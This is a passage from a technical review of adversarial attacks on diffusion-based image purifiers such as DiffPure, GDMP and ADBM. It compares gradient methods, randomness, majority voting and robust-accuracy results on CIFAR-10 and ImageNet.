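Kang and colleagues found a way to compute the gradient without shortening the purifier. Their segment-wise method first runs the purifier normally and saves only the intermediate images. It then goes back through the chain one step at a time. If $v$ is the gradient with respect to $u_{k-1}$, the method recomputes $F_k(u_k)$ from the saved image and takes

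$$\nabla_{u_k}L=\nabla_{u_k}\langle F_k(u_k),\,v\rangle$$

with $v$ held fixed. Afterwards it discards that step's activations. A CIFAR-10 image takes up about 12 kilobytes, so saving a hundred of them costs little more than a megabyte. The price is running the purifier twice. This is a form of gradient checkpointing, which developers already used for training large networks.

Checkpointing removes the memory limit, but the attack still takes a long time to run. Yeh and colleagues designed a purifier with two diffusion paths partly to make adaptive attacks require more computation. That may deter some attackers, but an attacker who prepares images in advance can wait.

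DiffAttack's second idea addresses vanishing gradients. Besides the classifier's loss, it maximizes

$$\mathcal L_{\text{dev}}=\mathbb E_t\big[\,w(t)\;\mathbb E\,d(x_t,x_t')\,\big],$$

where $x_t$ is the image on its way up to noise level $t$, $x_t'$ is the image at the same level on its way down, $d$ is a distance and $w(t)$ a weight. The purifier should bring the image back roughly the way it came, so pushing the two apart disrupts it. Because the loss applies at many noise levels, part of its gradient has only a short way to travel.

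Kang and colleagues support this with a theorem that bounds the total variation distance between the distributions of $x_t$ and $x_t'$ by the score model's error plus other terms. They conclude that a large distance indicates a large score error, but the bound is too loose to show this for the perturbations considered here. One of the other terms is $\sqrt{2-2e^{-C\|\delta\|^2}}$, with $C\approx1.2$ at $t^*=0.1$. For a perturbation $\delta$ that uses the full 8/255 on CIFAR-10, this term is about 1.4, while total variation distance cannot exceed 1.

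DiffAttack reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 47%. Kassis and colleagues (2025) point out that DiffAttack still used the adjoint method against DiffPure, so its extra loss may have made up for inaccurate gradients. When they gave the ordinary attack and DiffAttack the same exact gradients, the extra loss made no difference against DiffPure on CIFAR-10 and weakened the attack on one ImageNet classifier.

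*ADBM* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2024) ran the most direct test of DiffPure. It used checkpointing to compute gradients through all 100 of DiffPure's steps, and attacked with 200 steps of PGD and 20 random runs per PGD step. Accuracy fell to 45.8%. Doubling the number of runs gave 45.6%, and doubling the PGD steps gave 46.2%, so running this attack for longer would probably not help.

With DDIM denoising, which adds no fresh noise, accuracy under attack was 41% with either 100 steps or a single step. If the long chain were still preventing the attacker from getting a useful gradient, cutting it to one step should have lowered accuracy. The remaining robustness must come from something else, such as the random noise that DiffPure adds at the start.

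### Errors in the attack code

A checkpointed gradient is exact only if the second pass through the purifier reproduces the first. Kassis and colleagues examined implementation errors and measured the effect of each, usually on a single CIFAR-10 image.

- **Mismatched time steps.** A widely used solver, torchsde, stores the time in a different number format from the code that recomputes each step. The rounding differences accumulate, and the network receives slightly different times on the two passes. At $t^*=0.1$, the difference between the wrong gradient and the right one was as long as the right gradient itself.
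- **Missing guidance gradients.** GDMP compares the image with the input at every step, so the input also affects the result through the guidance. Earlier attacks ignored this route.
- **Mixed step sizes.** The code of DiffHammer, a 2024 attack, saved images from a purifier with small steps and then applied derivatives meant for steps twice as large.
- **Too few random runs.** Most studies averaged 10 to 20 gradients per attack step. The variation between averages kept falling until about 64.

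The measurement by Kassis and colleagues doesn't establish their claim that gradients from mismatched time steps are nearly perpendicular to the correct ones. Two perpendicular gradients of equal length would differ by 141% of that length. A difference of 100% would put them 60 degrees apart, and a gradient that far off could still help an attacker. Kassis and colleagues also inferred that earlier studies used torchsde, but didn't show that the error had affected each one.

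For one round of GDMP, the complete gradient is

$$\nabla_xL=\sqrt{\alpha}\,\nabla_{u_n}L+\sum_{k}\Big(\frac{\partial u_{k-1}}{\partial x}\Big)^{\!\top}\nabla_{u_{k-1}}L,$$

where $n$ is the number of denoising steps and each term in the sum is the effect of the input on one step through the guidance, with $u_k$ held fixed. The guidance is itself a gradient, so the attacker needs second derivatives, which standard software doesn't keep by default.

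On the test image, leaving out the guidance gradients produced an error more than 10,000 times as long as the correct gradient. That image may be unusual, because Lee and Kim had already reduced GDMP's accuracy to 24% with an attack that, according to Kassis and colleagues, also left out these gradients.

Omitting the guidance gradients matters most for MimicDiffusion, a 2024 purifier that generates the image from pure noise and uses the input only as guidance. Its developers reported robust accuracy of about 92%. When the attack included these gradients, robust accuracy was 26% to 28%, even with a majority vote over 128 purifications.

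The corrected module, DiffGrad, saves every intermediate image and the random seed for the noise, and uses the same time values on both passes. Kassis and colleagues checked that each recomputed image matched the saved one exactly. DiffGrad also purifies many copies of an image in parallel, which makes it practical to average 128 gradients per attack step.

### How far the measured accuracy fell

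The table lists tests on CIFAR-10 with an l-infinity budget of 8/255. In every test, the final attacked image is purified once and counts as correct if the classifier then labels it correctly. Where the attack column gives two numbers, the first is the number of attack steps and the second is the number of random runs averaged at each step. The classifiers are WideResNets of two sizes.

| Purifier | Tested by | Gradient | Attack | Classifier | Robust accuracy |
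|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | Nie and colleagues | Adjoint | AutoAttack, 100 × 20 | 28-10 | 70.6% |
| DiffPure | Lee and Kim | Adjoint | PGD, 200 × 20 | 28-10 | 74.4% |
| DiffPure | Lee and Kim | Surrogate | AutoAttack, 100 × 20 | 28-10 | 63.6% |
| DiffPure | Lee and Kim | Surrogate | PGD, 200 × 20 | 28-10 | 46.8% |
| DiffPure | Lee and Kim | Surrogate | PGD, 200 × 20 | 70-16 | 51.1% |
| DiffPure | Kang and colleagues | Adjoint | AutoAttack with intermediate losses | 28-10 | 46.9% |
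| DiffPure | Li and colleagues | Checkpointed | PGD, 200 × 20 | 70-16 | 45.8% |
| DiffPure | Yiming Liu and colleagues | Checkpointed | AutoAttack | 28-10 | 62.1% |
| DiffPure | Kassis and colleagues | DiffGrad | AutoAttack, 10 × 128 | 28-10 | 48.0% |
| GDMP | Lee and Kim | BPDA | BPDA, 100 × 20 | 28-10 | 75.6% |
| GDMP | Lee and Kim | Surrogate | PGD, 200 × 20 | 28-10 | 24.1% |
| GDMP | Li and colleagues | Checkpointed | PGD, 200 × 20 | 70-16 | 22.1% |
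| GDMP | Kassis and colleagues | DiffGrad | AutoAttack, 10 × 128 | 28-10 | 19.5% |

Kassis and colleagues present their 48.05% for DiffPure as a fall from the 62.11% reported by Yiming Liu and colleagues, who also used checkpointing. That comparison suggests that the earlier code had faulty gradients, but 48.05% is not a new low for DiffPure.

They quote Lee and Kim's results as 48.28% for DiffPure and 24.53% for GDMP, but these are the averages plus one standard deviation. The averages were 46.84% and 24.06%. The drop to 19.53% for GDMP is therefore 4.5 points rather than 5, and with 256 test images, the standard error of the new figure alone is about 2.5 points.

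Their attack used less computation, with ten steps of 128 runs each for a total of 1,280 gradients per image, compared with 4,000 for Lee and Kim. The advantage of better gradients is clearer under a stricter rule, which counts an image as broken if any of 20 purifications is misclassified. Under this rule, Yiming Liu and colleagues reported 56% accuracy for DiffPure, and Kassis and colleagues measured 31%.

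For the larger classifier, replacing the surrogate gradients with exact ones lowered accuracy under PGD from 51.1% to 45.8%, with the same steps and random runs. Most of the drop from 71% had already come from abandoning the adjoint method.

### Does the attack steer the score model?

Diffusion purification is supposed to return natural images whatever the attacker does. Kassis and colleagues argue that this fails because an attack with full gradients targets the score model instead of the classifier, and they offer a theorem in support. It states that the attack optimizes the score model's weights so as to maximize

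$$Q(x)=\mathbb E_{\hat x}\big[\Pr(\text{wrong class}\mid\hat x)\big],$$

where $\hat x$ is a random purification of $x$.

The attacker can't change the trained weights, which stay the same throughout. The theorem's notation, $\theta^t_x$, makes them a function of the input to express that the network behaves differently on different images.

The proof first expresses $Q$ as an average over all possible denoising paths, weighted by each path's probability given the input $x$. In this form, the value the classifier assigns to a given output is fixed, and changing $x$ only changes the probabilities of the paths. The proof then rewrites the average in terms of the random noise, which doesn't depend on $x$. The gradient of $Q$ is therefore the average of the gradients from individual runs, which is what EOT computes.

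This is correct, but it adds little to the chain rule and the usual reasoning behind EOT. Consider a purifier with no score model, which only adds noise to a single pixel: $g(x)=x+\sigma z$. If $m$ is the classifier's probability for the correct class, then

$$\frac{d}{dx}\,\mathbb E[m(x+\sigma z)]=\frac1\sigma\,\mathbb E[m(x+\sigma z)\,z]=\mathbb E[m'(x+\sigma z)] .$$

The middle expression treats the classifier's output as a fixed number, as in the first part of the proof, while the last uses only the classifier's derivative. Both are the same gradient, so we can't tell from the form of the expression which network is responsible.

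The theorem also doesn't show how often attacks succeed. It would hold even for a purifier whose output didn't depend on its input, and no attack could affect such a purifier. The theorem doesn't establish that the purified images are unnatural either, since they may be natural images that the classifier gets wrong. Attributing the failures to the score model would require evidence about the purified images, such as evidence that they are improbable under an independent model of natural images.

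An attacker with accurate gradients needs no special loss to influence the denoising, because the ordinary gradient already accounts for it. The comparison with DiffAttack mostly supports this.

### Why BPDA fits diffusion purifiers badly

DiffPure had kept 81% accuracy under BPDA, which treats the purifier as the identity function when computing gradients. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, July 2026) examined how well this assumption fits different purifiers. Blurring filters and JPEG left clean images nearly unchanged, while diffusion purifiers made strong, structured changes to them.

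They compared the two kinds of gradient on 500 ImageNet-style photographs with a ResNet-50 and a budget of 4/255. Each attack computed its perturbations on a small DDIM purifier with three denoising steps. They then tested the perturbed images on purifiers the attacker had never accessed. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Purifier tested | Identity stand-in (BPDA) | Gradient through the DDIM purifier |
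|---|---|---|
| Mean filter | 78% | 94% |
| Gaussian noise and blur | 82% | 96% |
| JPEG | 54% | 82% |
| DiffPure | 16% | 64% |
| Sample-specific noise injection | 64% | 91% |

BPDA did worse in every row, but its failure against DiffPure stands out. The last row shows that diffusion purifiers differ in this respect.

The size of the changes to clean images is only indirect evidence for the explanation. BPDA needs the purifier's derivative to be close to the identity, which can be true even when the output is far from the input. For example, a purifier that added the same large pattern to every image would have a derivative exactly equal to the identity.

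In another, more relevant measurement, Wang and colleagues added random noise to the input several times and recorded how each output pixel responded. At many locations, the output moved in the same direction whether the noise had brightened or darkened that pixel. The identity function predicts that the output moves with the input, so it is a poor approximation at those locations.

### ADBM: learning to remove the perturbation

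DiffPure works well only if an attacked image looks much like a clean one after noise is added to both. Li and colleagues argue that the two still differ at usable noise levels, so a network trained only on clean images has not learned to remove what is left of the attack. Their purifier, the adversarial diffusion bridge model (ADBM), learns to map noisy attacked images back to clean ones.

Let $x_0$ be a clean image, $\epsilon_a$ a perturbation and $T$ the step at which noising stops. Write $r_t=(1-\bar\alpha_t)/\bar\alpha_t$ for the strength of the noise relative to the image at step $t$. Training images contain some of each ingredient:

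$$x_t^d=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,\Big(x_0+\frac{r_t}{r_T}\,\epsilon_a\Big)+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\varepsilon .$$

At $t=T$, this is exactly a noised attacked image. The share of the perturbation then shrinks to zero as $t$ does, so the path ends at the clean image. The network learns to predict the noise and the perturbation together, with the loss

$$\Big\|\,\varepsilon+\frac{\sqrt{r_t}}{r_T}\,\epsilon_a-\varepsilon_\theta(x_t^d,t)\Big\|^2 .$$

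At $T=100$, the first step of denoising, the target is the noise plus about 2.9 times the perturbation. Subtracting the predicted target with the usual formula would remove both the noise and the perturbation. Without $\epsilon_a$, the loss is the ordinary DDPM loss, so Li and colleagues could fine-tune an existing diffusion model for about a tenth of its original training time.

The perturbations come from a three-step PGD attack through the denoiser and a fixed classifier. Li and colleagues kept the noise and the noise level the same while computing each perturbation, which avoids averaging over random runs. When they let either vary, or left the classifier out, most of ADBM's advantage over DiffPure disappeared.

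For ADBM, the expected squared error of one-step purification is provably at most a constant times the training loss, so a loss of zero would mean perfect recovery. But the loss can't reach zero, because different clean images can lead to the same noisy one. Nie and colleagues' bound for DiffPure can't reach zero either. ADBM's guarantee also covers only perturbations like those in training, and an attacker will look for others.

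Li and colleagues compared the two purifiers under their own strong attack, which used checkpointed gradients, 200 PGD steps and 20 random runs per step. Both purifiers ran with five DDIM steps, which is why DiffPure's score differs from the 45.8% above. The last row shows the strongest adversarially trained network in the comparison, which they tested with AutoAttack.

| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 | Clean accuracy | l-infinity 8/255 | l1 12 | l2 1 |
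|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 92.5% | 42.2% | 44.3% | 60.8% |
| ADBM | 91.9% | 47.7% | 49.6% | 63.3% |
| Adversarial training | 93.3% | 70.7% | 8.5% | 29.0% |

ADBM gained 5.5 points against the type of attack it was trained on and somewhat less on average against the other two. The standard deviations were around two points, so the l2 gain is uncertain. Against l-infinity attacks, ADBM remained 23 points behind adversarial training, but it was far more robust when the type of attack changed. A purifier trained with one classifier also worked about as well with other classifiers.

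ADBM averaged 93% on SVHN against attackers who could only query the system or reuse perturbations from an unprotected classifier. DiffPure averaged 92%, so the two defenses differ little under these attacks.

The 47.7% figure comes from an attack run by ADBM's own developers. They had checked that more steps and more random runs didn't make the attack stronger against DiffPure. This is reassuring, but ADBM is a different network and might respond differently. The 2026 study by Wang and colleagues lists ADBM among diffusion purifiers but does not attack it.

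## DiffHammer and majority voting: how much of the robustness is randomness

A diffusion purifier draws new random noise on every run, so the same image can get different labels when purified twice. *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) purified attacked CIFAR-10 images ten times each with DiffPure, and 46% of the images were classified correctly in some runs and incorrectly in others. An attacker can resubmit such an image until it is misclassified, while a defender can purify it several times and take a majority vote on the label.

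### Repeated submission and voting

Suppose one purification in ten gives the wrong label. An attacker who submits the image ten times has a $1-0.9^{10}$, or 65%, chance of succeeding at least once. If the defender instead purifies the image ten times and takes the most frequent label, the attacker needs six or more wrong runs, which happens about 0.015% of the time.

However, voting amplifies whichever result is more common. If the attacker has raised the failure rate to 60%, the same vote is wrong about 63% of the time, and a vote over 100 purifications is wrong about 97% of the time. These figures assume all failed runs give the same wrong label. If the wrong votes are split between several labels, the correct label can win with four votes out of ten.

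Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, call the danger of repeated submission the "Nag Factor", after children who keep asking until their parents give in. If a random defence classifies an image correctly with probability $p < 1$, it does so $N$ times in a row with probability $p^N$, which approaches zero as $N$ grows. The attacker can exploit this without gradients, as long as they can see whether each attempt worked. A defence with fixed noise gives the same answer every time, so resubmitting the same image gains nothing.

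Voting reduces this danger but doesn't remove it. Lucas and colleagues tested randomized smoothing, a defence that adds noise to many copies of an image and takes a vote on their labels. Even with 100 copies per vote, repeated submissions lowered its accuracy below that of the same system with fixed noise, because the votes on some images are close to a tie.

The number of attempts an attacker gets depends on the setting. A face-recognition login may allow five, while a spam filter usually sets no limit. A defender could compute the noise from the image and a secret key, so resubmitting the same image always gives the same result. But an attacker could still get new noise by slightly changing one pixel.

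There are therefore three ways to score a random purifier. The average score is the share of all purifications that the classifier gets right. Worst-of-N robustness counts an image only if all $N$ purifications are right, and the majority-vote score counts it if the vote is right. One purification per image is enough to estimate the average over a large test set, but it can't show how often individual images fail. Wang, Fu and colleagues prove that an unbiased estimate of the chance of surviving $M$ submissions exists only if the tester runs at least $M$ purifications. If $n$ of $N$ purifications fail, the best such estimate is

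$$\binom{N-M}{n}\Big/\binom{N}{n}.$$

With two failures in ten runs and an attacker who gets five attempts, this gives 10/45, or 22%.

### DiffHammer: choosing which runs to attack

EOT's averaging works well if the perturbations that fool one run also tend to fool the others. Wang, Fu and colleagues argue that diffusion purifiers often violate this assumption, so the gradients from different runs conflict and their average doesn't help fool any of them.

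For example, suppose the perturbation is a single number $r$ between −1 and 1, and that 60% of runs fail when $r$ is above 0.5 while the other 40% fail when it is below −0.5. If the loss is $-(r-1)^2$ for the larger group and $-(r+1)^2$ for the smaller one, the average loss is highest at $r=0.2$, where no run fails. An attacker who ignored the smaller group would choose $r=1$ and fool 60% of the runs. This choice also maximizes the average failure rate, but the attacker can't find it by following the gradient of that rate, which is flat almost everywhere.

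DiffHammer tries to find the largest group of runs that one perturbation can fool. It uses expectation maximization, a standard method that alternates between guessing which group each item belongs to and optimizing as if the guess were right. Each attack step works as follows:

1. Purify the current image ten times. For each run $i$, record the loss $L_i$ and its gradient $g_i$ with respect to the purified image.
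2. Find the shift $\Delta$ that would make as many runs as possible fail if it were applied to all ten purified images, by maximizing $\sum_i\sigma(L_i+\Delta^\top g_i)$. The function $\sigma$ turns a loss into a probability of failure.
3. Give each run the weight $q_i=\sigma(L_i+\Delta^\top g_i)$, which estimates the probability that it belongs to the group.
4. Add up the gradients $g_i$ with these weights, send the sum back through one representative purification, and update the image.

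Backpropagating through one purification instead of ten makes computing the gradient about ten times faster. It also weakens the attack slightly, since using all ten lowered DiffPure's average accuracy by another 3.5 points. Skipping the purifier in the backward pass, as BPDA does, raised accuracy by 27 points.

Wang, Fu and colleagues tested three purifiers, DiffPure, GDMP and LM (likelihood maximization), on 512 CIFAR-10 images with a WideResNet-70-16 and a budget of 8/255. LM searches near the input for an image whose noise the diffusion model can predict accurately. PixelDefend is similar but uses PixelCNN instead of a diffusion model.

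| Attack | DiffPure, average | DiffPure, worst of 10 | GDMP, average | GDMP, worst of 10 | LM, average | LM, worst of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.0% | 76.6% | 93.3% | 83.8% | 87.8% | 74.6% |
| BPDA with EOT | 70.7% | 36.7% | 80.6% | 52.0% | 55.3% | 27.5% |
| PGD with EOT | 52.7% | 31.1% | 49.4% | 36.9% | 18.0% | 9.4% |
| DiffHammer | 42.5% | 22.7% | 41.6% | 27.5% | 16.2% | 8.0% |

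Worst-of-10 scores are low partly for reasons unrelated to the attack. Without an attack, DiffPure's accuracy fell from 91% to 77% when all ten runs had to be right. On CIFAR-100, the classifier was right on 53% of DiffPure's purifications of unattacked images, but it was right in all ten runs for only 27% of the images.

DiffHammer lowered DiffPure's average by ten points compared with PGD, usually within 10 to 30 steps. Simpler methods achieved most of this reduction. DMI and TMI, two older attacks designed to make perturbations transfer between models, lowered the average to 46% and 45% when they treated each random run as a separate model. This suggests that PGD was missing effective perturbations, but finding them may not require sorting the runs into groups.

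### The same tests with corrected gradients

DiffHammer's gradients contained errors, so Kassis and colleagues repeated the comparison with DiffGrad, their module for computing exact gradients. They used 256 images, the same type of classifier and up to 100 attack steps. "Standard attack" in the table means AutoAttack with the full gradient.

| Attack | DiffPure, worst of 10 | DiffPure, vote of 10 | GDMP, worst of 10 | GDMP, vote of 10 |
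|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.1% | 91.0% | 91.8% | 92.2% |
| BPDA | 32.8% | 72.3% | 27.7% | 53.5% |
| Standard attack | 17.2% | 39.5% | 7.0% | 16.8% |
| DiffAttack | 15.6% | 39.5% | 3.9% | 14.5% |
| DiffHammer | 10.2% | 38.3% | 7.8% | 25.4% |

Kassis and colleagues compare the standard attack's results with the PGD scores from the DiffHammer paper, but seem to have swapped the scores for the two purifiers. The original worst-of-10 scores were 31% for DiffPure and 37% for GDMP, so the drop for GDMP is larger than their table shows.

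The worst-of-10 scores are also lower than ten submissions of one finished image would produce. Kassis and colleagues purify the image ten times at every attack step and stop as soon as any run fails, which gives the attack up to 1,000 chances. If each run had a 0.2% chance of failing, the attack would find a failure 86% of the time in 1,000 runs but only 2% of the time in ten submissions. A real attacker could run the same search on a private copy of the purifier, but a chance failure there might not recur when the defender purifies the image with new random noise. DiffHammer's algorithm also returns the lowest score from any step, so the same caution applies to its results.

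Under the standard attack, voting more than doubled both purifiers' scores compared with the worst of ten runs. But DiffPure's 39% with voting is still below the 46% that Li and colleagues had measured for single purifications with the same type of classifier. Voting helps when an image fails only occasionally, but not when it fails in most runs. It also takes ten times the computation of a single run. On ImageNet at 4/255, with eight purifications per image, the worst-case scores were 12% to 21%, and voting classified 30% to 33% of images correctly. Kassis and colleagues then designed smoother perturbations that defeat voting almost completely.

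### Do the runs divide into fixed groups?

Kassis and colleagues reject DiffHammer's premise that some purification runs are vulnerable and others aren't. In their view, an attacker with accurate gradients can steer the purification, so no fixed set of runs is safe and DiffHammer's weighting only hinders the attack. Under majority voting, DiffHammer did about as well as the standard attack against DiffPure. It did clearly worse against GDMP, leaving accuracy at 25%, compared with 17% under the standard attack.

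However, DiffHammer was the strongest attack on DiffPure under worst-of-10 scoring, at 10% compared with 17% for the standard attack. Kassis and colleagues attribute differences of this size to chance, but this one amounts to 18 of 256 images, more than two standard errors. Both results make sense for an attack that concentrates on the runs that are easiest to fool, which should help when one failure is enough but not when most runs must fail.

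An attacker's ability to steer the purification doesn't rule out groups either. Each run might be easy to steer with its own perturbation, but the attacker has to choose one perturbation before knowing which noise the defender will draw. DiffHammer also re-estimates the groups at every step, so in practice it doesn't treat them as fixed.

However, the evidence for distinct groups is not strong. Wang, Fu and colleagues found that gradients from the two estimated groups pointed in clearly different directions, but the algorithm had formed the groups using gradients, so some separation was likely anyway. They suggest that the conflict arises because the images within a class vary. For example, the easiest way to turn a cat into a dog may be through one breed in some runs and another in others. They tested this idea only on artificial two-dimensional data and say the causes are not fully understood.

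### Purifiers in front of adversarially trained classifiers

Wang, Fu and colleagues tested whether a purifier and an adversarially trained classifier each stop some of the attacks that get past the other. They used classifiers trained with AWP and TRADES, two refinements of adversarial training. The table gives the lowest accuracy under any of their four attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

| Classifier and score | No purifier | DiffPure | GDMP | LM |
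|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWP, average | 60.0% | 51.8% | 58.3% | 56.5% |
| AWP, worst of 10 | 60.0% | 35.2% | 45.7% | 40.4% |
| TRADES, average | 53.1% | 49.3% | 51.6% | 53.1% |
| TRADES, worst of 10 | 53.1% | 31.8% | 41.4% | 39.3% |

No purifier improved the average, and five of the six combinations lowered it. Submitting the same image repeatedly made the losses much larger, because the classifiers without a purifier give the same answer every time. Lee and Kim had found a similar loss with DiffPure.

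Something similar had happened with earlier defences. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* re-tested nine defences that adjust the image or the classifier for each input, most of them without a diffusion model. Four weakened a classifier that was already robust. In the worst case, accuracy fell from 49% to 44% and classification took 40 times as long. Another purifier had a reported accuracy of 79%, but under a stronger attack the system scored 67%, the same as the classifier alone.

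One likely reason is that adversarial training prepares a classifier for small perturbations of ordinary photographs, while a diffusion purifier makes larger changes that were not in the classifier's training data. Training the classifier on purified images might help, but the purifier would then stop being a separate part that works with any classifier.

### Giving the attacker the random draws

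A tester can find out how much of the protection comes from randomness by giving the attacker the random numbers in advance. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) did this in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, using a DDPM purifier with 100 noising steps on CIFAR-10. They attacked 1,024 images with 20 steps of PGD and a budget of 8/255. The purifier draws noise once at the start and again at every denoising step, so the researchers revealed the two kinds of noise separately.

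| Noise the attacker knows | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 47.3% |
| Noise added at the start | 45.4% |
| Noise added during denoising | 35.3% |
| Both | 16.8% |

Hiding either kind of noise from the attacker was enough to preserve much of the robustness. A DDIM purifier, whose only randomness is the starting noise, lost nearly all its robustness once the attacker knew that noise.

Liu and Wei did a similar experiment, using the same random seeds in the attack and the test. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under PGD fell from 71.9% to 23.7%. On ImageNet, at a budget of 4/255, accuracy under BPDA fell from 63.7% to 29.5%. These drops overstate the role of randomness, because the attacks on the random purifiers used gradients from single runs. Attacks with EOT lowered the random purifiers' accuracy to 59% on both datasets. The 29.5% is also a doubtful estimate of the robustness that remains without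 randomness, because BPDA works poorly against diffusion purifiers.

On CIFAR-10, the two studies suggest that randomness accounts for roughly half to two thirds of the robustness measured under strong attacks. The lower estimate comes from comparing Liu and Wei's 23.7% with Li and colleagues' 46%, and the higher one from comparing 16.8% with 47.3%. Stronger attacks could still lower any of these percentages.

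Lucas and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion in 2023, that most of the robustness came from the denoising. Under attack, DiffPure kept 67% accuracy with fixed noise, 83% when it alternated between two noise patterns, and 88% with random noise. But 88% is almost DiffPure's clean accuracy, so their attack on the random version had hardly worked. They used DiffPure's original code, whose gradients later proved inaccurate. They also describe the starting noise as DiffPure's only random component, although the denoising is random too. If they fixed only the starting noise, their test left most of the useful randomness in place.

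### Is protection by randomness real?

Liu and Wei describe the robustness gained from randomness as gradient masking, which implies that a successful perturbation exists but the attack failed to find it. Liu and colleagues think the protection is real, because the attacker can't know the noise in advance and no single perturbation works for every draw of it. Which view is right depends on whether some perturbation within the budget would fool most runs.

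To test this, Liu and colleagues restricted the purifier to 128 sets of noise, all known to the attacker. A perturbation computed from the average gradient over all 128 sets raised the classifier's loss only moderately, while one computed for a single known set raised it steeply. The test covered 128 images and used a one-step attack. An attack with many steps might have found a perturbation that works for more sets.

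Liu and Wei's measurements also suggest that different draws require different attacks. When they computed perturbations for one fixed seed and tested them with another, accuracy was 77%, about as high as when PGD attacked the random purifier without averaging. Perturbations for different seeds had a correlation of 0.08, where 1 would mean identical directions, and a perturbation found with EOT had a correlation of 0.17 with the one for a particular seed. They therefore describe EOT as a transfer attack, since it optimizes a perturbation against an average of many purifiers and then uses it against one of them.

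This doesn't rule out a better shared perturbation. Better gradients and selective attacks have repeatedly found perturbations that work for more of the runs, so some of the earlier protection was certainly masking. But a perturbation tailored to one draw will always have an advantage over one that must work for all of them, and the attacker can't use that advantage without knowing the draw. So some of the protection is real against an attacker with a single attempt, though it is much weaker against one who can keep submitting.

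### What the purifier does when the noise is fixed

Liu and Wei also purified the same CIFAR-10 image repeatedly with different noise. The results spread over a ball of radius 3.3, compared with 1.0 for the small changes an attacker might make. When they fixed the noise and varied the input within that radius of 1.0, the outputs stayed within 0.24 of their centre. With fixed noise, purification therefore sends an image and its attacked copies to nearly the same place, although that place may be far from the original.

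They measure this shrinkage with a compression rate,

$$\mathrm{CR}=\frac{\|f(x_0+\eta)-f(x_0)\|}{\|\eta\|},$$

where $f$ is the purifier with fixed noise, $x_0$ a clean image and $\eta$ a small random change. A rate of 0.23 means that the change keeps 23% of its length. If an attack shrinks by the same factor, a budget of 8/255 becomes roughly 1.8/255 by the time the image reaches the classifier. The share of images that the bare classifier gets right at this smaller budget should then predict the robust accuracy of the whole system.

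| Purifier, 100 steps with fixed noise | Compression rate | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDIM | 0.28 | 10.6% | 10.9% |
| DDPM | 0.23 | 26.0% | 23.7% |
| DDPM without the noise at the start | 0.20 | 40.9% | 34.9% |

The predictions are good for such a simple rule. The clear errors are overestimates, perhaps because an attacker can look for directions that shrink less than random ones. The last row is a problem for the idea that purification works by masking the perturbation with noise, because the purifier that skipped the initial noising was the most robust once the attacker knew the noise.

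Denoising shrinks some changes more than others, and a simplified model shows why. Suppose the images follow a Gaussian distribution with variance $\sigma_i^2$ in direction $i$. A step of size $h$ along the score multiplies any deviation in that direction by $1-h/\sigma_i^2$. With $h=0.01$, the step halves a deviation in a direction with variance 0.02 but shrinks one in a direction with variance 1 by only 1%. Natural images vary little in directions that lead off their surface, so denoising mostly removes the part of a perturbation that points off the surface. This is an approximate manifold projection, and like the earlier ones it largely preserves perturbations along the surface.

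The 2026 measurements by Wang and colleagues fit this picture, since the purifiers more often weakened or redirected a perturbation than removed it entirely.

### ADDT: training the purifier on attacks

If the denoising itself removes perturbations poorly, training might improve it. Liu and colleagues propose adversarial denoising diffusion training (ADDT), which fine-tunes a diffusion model on attacked images. Like ADBM, ADDT trains the network to remove perturbations along with the noise.

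Each training round begins with a clean image and a random noise level. The method adds noise and a perturbation $\delta$, the network predicts the clean image in one step, and the prediction goes to a classifier. The method then changes $\delta$ to increase the classifier's loss and repeats this five times. Finally, it updates the diffusion model to recover the clean image from the perturbed, noisy image.

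Diffusion models expect Gaussian noise, and adversarial perturbations don't look like it. ADDT therefore replaces the values in $\delta$ with random Gaussian values in the same order of size. Suppose that $\delta$ is $(0.01,-0.03,0.02)$ and the random values are 1.7, −1.1 and 0.4. The smallest random value goes where $\delta$ is smallest, and so on, which gives $(0.4,-1.1,1.7)$. With $\varepsilon_\delta$ for the result and $\varepsilon$ for ordinary noise, the training image is

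$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\Big(\sqrt{1-\lambda_t^2}\;\varepsilon+\lambda_t\,\varepsilon_\delta\Big).$$

The weight $\lambda_t$ is never more than 0.3. At step 100 it is about 0.09, so the perturbation supplies less than 1% of the noise's variance.

The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy before and after ADDT with a WideResNet-28-10. The l-infinity budget is 8/255, and the PGD columns give the number of attack steps and the number of random runs averaged at each step.

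| Purifier | Clean accuracy | PGD, 20 × 10 | PGD, 200 × 20 | Corrected AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM | 85.9% → 85.6% | 47.3% → 51.5% | 41.0% → 46.2% | 46.9% → 48.6% |
| DDIM | 89.0% → 88.2% | 43.2% → 47.9% | 36.2% → 41.1% | 40.6% → 44.7% |
| DiffPure | 89.3% → 89.9% | 56.0% → 62.1% | 48.9% → 55.8% | 56.3% → 58.2% |

(The AutoAttack scores for DDIM come from a version with 100 denoising steps instead of 10.)

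ADDT raised accuracy under the stronger PGD attack by 5 to 7 points, with almost no loss of clean accuracy. The gain was only about 2 points for DDPM and DiffPure under AutoAttack. On ImageNet, accuracy under the stronger PGD attack rose from 35.3% to 35.8%, well within the margin of error for 1,024 images.

AutoAttack treated an image as broken after one misclassification, even if the classifier would label it correctly after most later purifications. Liu and colleagues changed it to test each candidate 20 times and keep the most effective one. This lowered DiffPure's measured accuracy from 62% to 56%, so the 62% that Kassis and colleagues used as a baseline was partly due to a scoring error.

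The training also improved accuracy when the attacker knew all the noise, which suggests that the network had become better at removing perturbations. Fine-tuning on clean images did not improve DDPM's robust accuracy, and neither did training on perturbations chosen only to make the network's reconstruction worse. The perturbations had to come from attacks on a classifier, but the resulting purifier also protected other classifiers. Training took 12 hours on four ordinary graphics cards.

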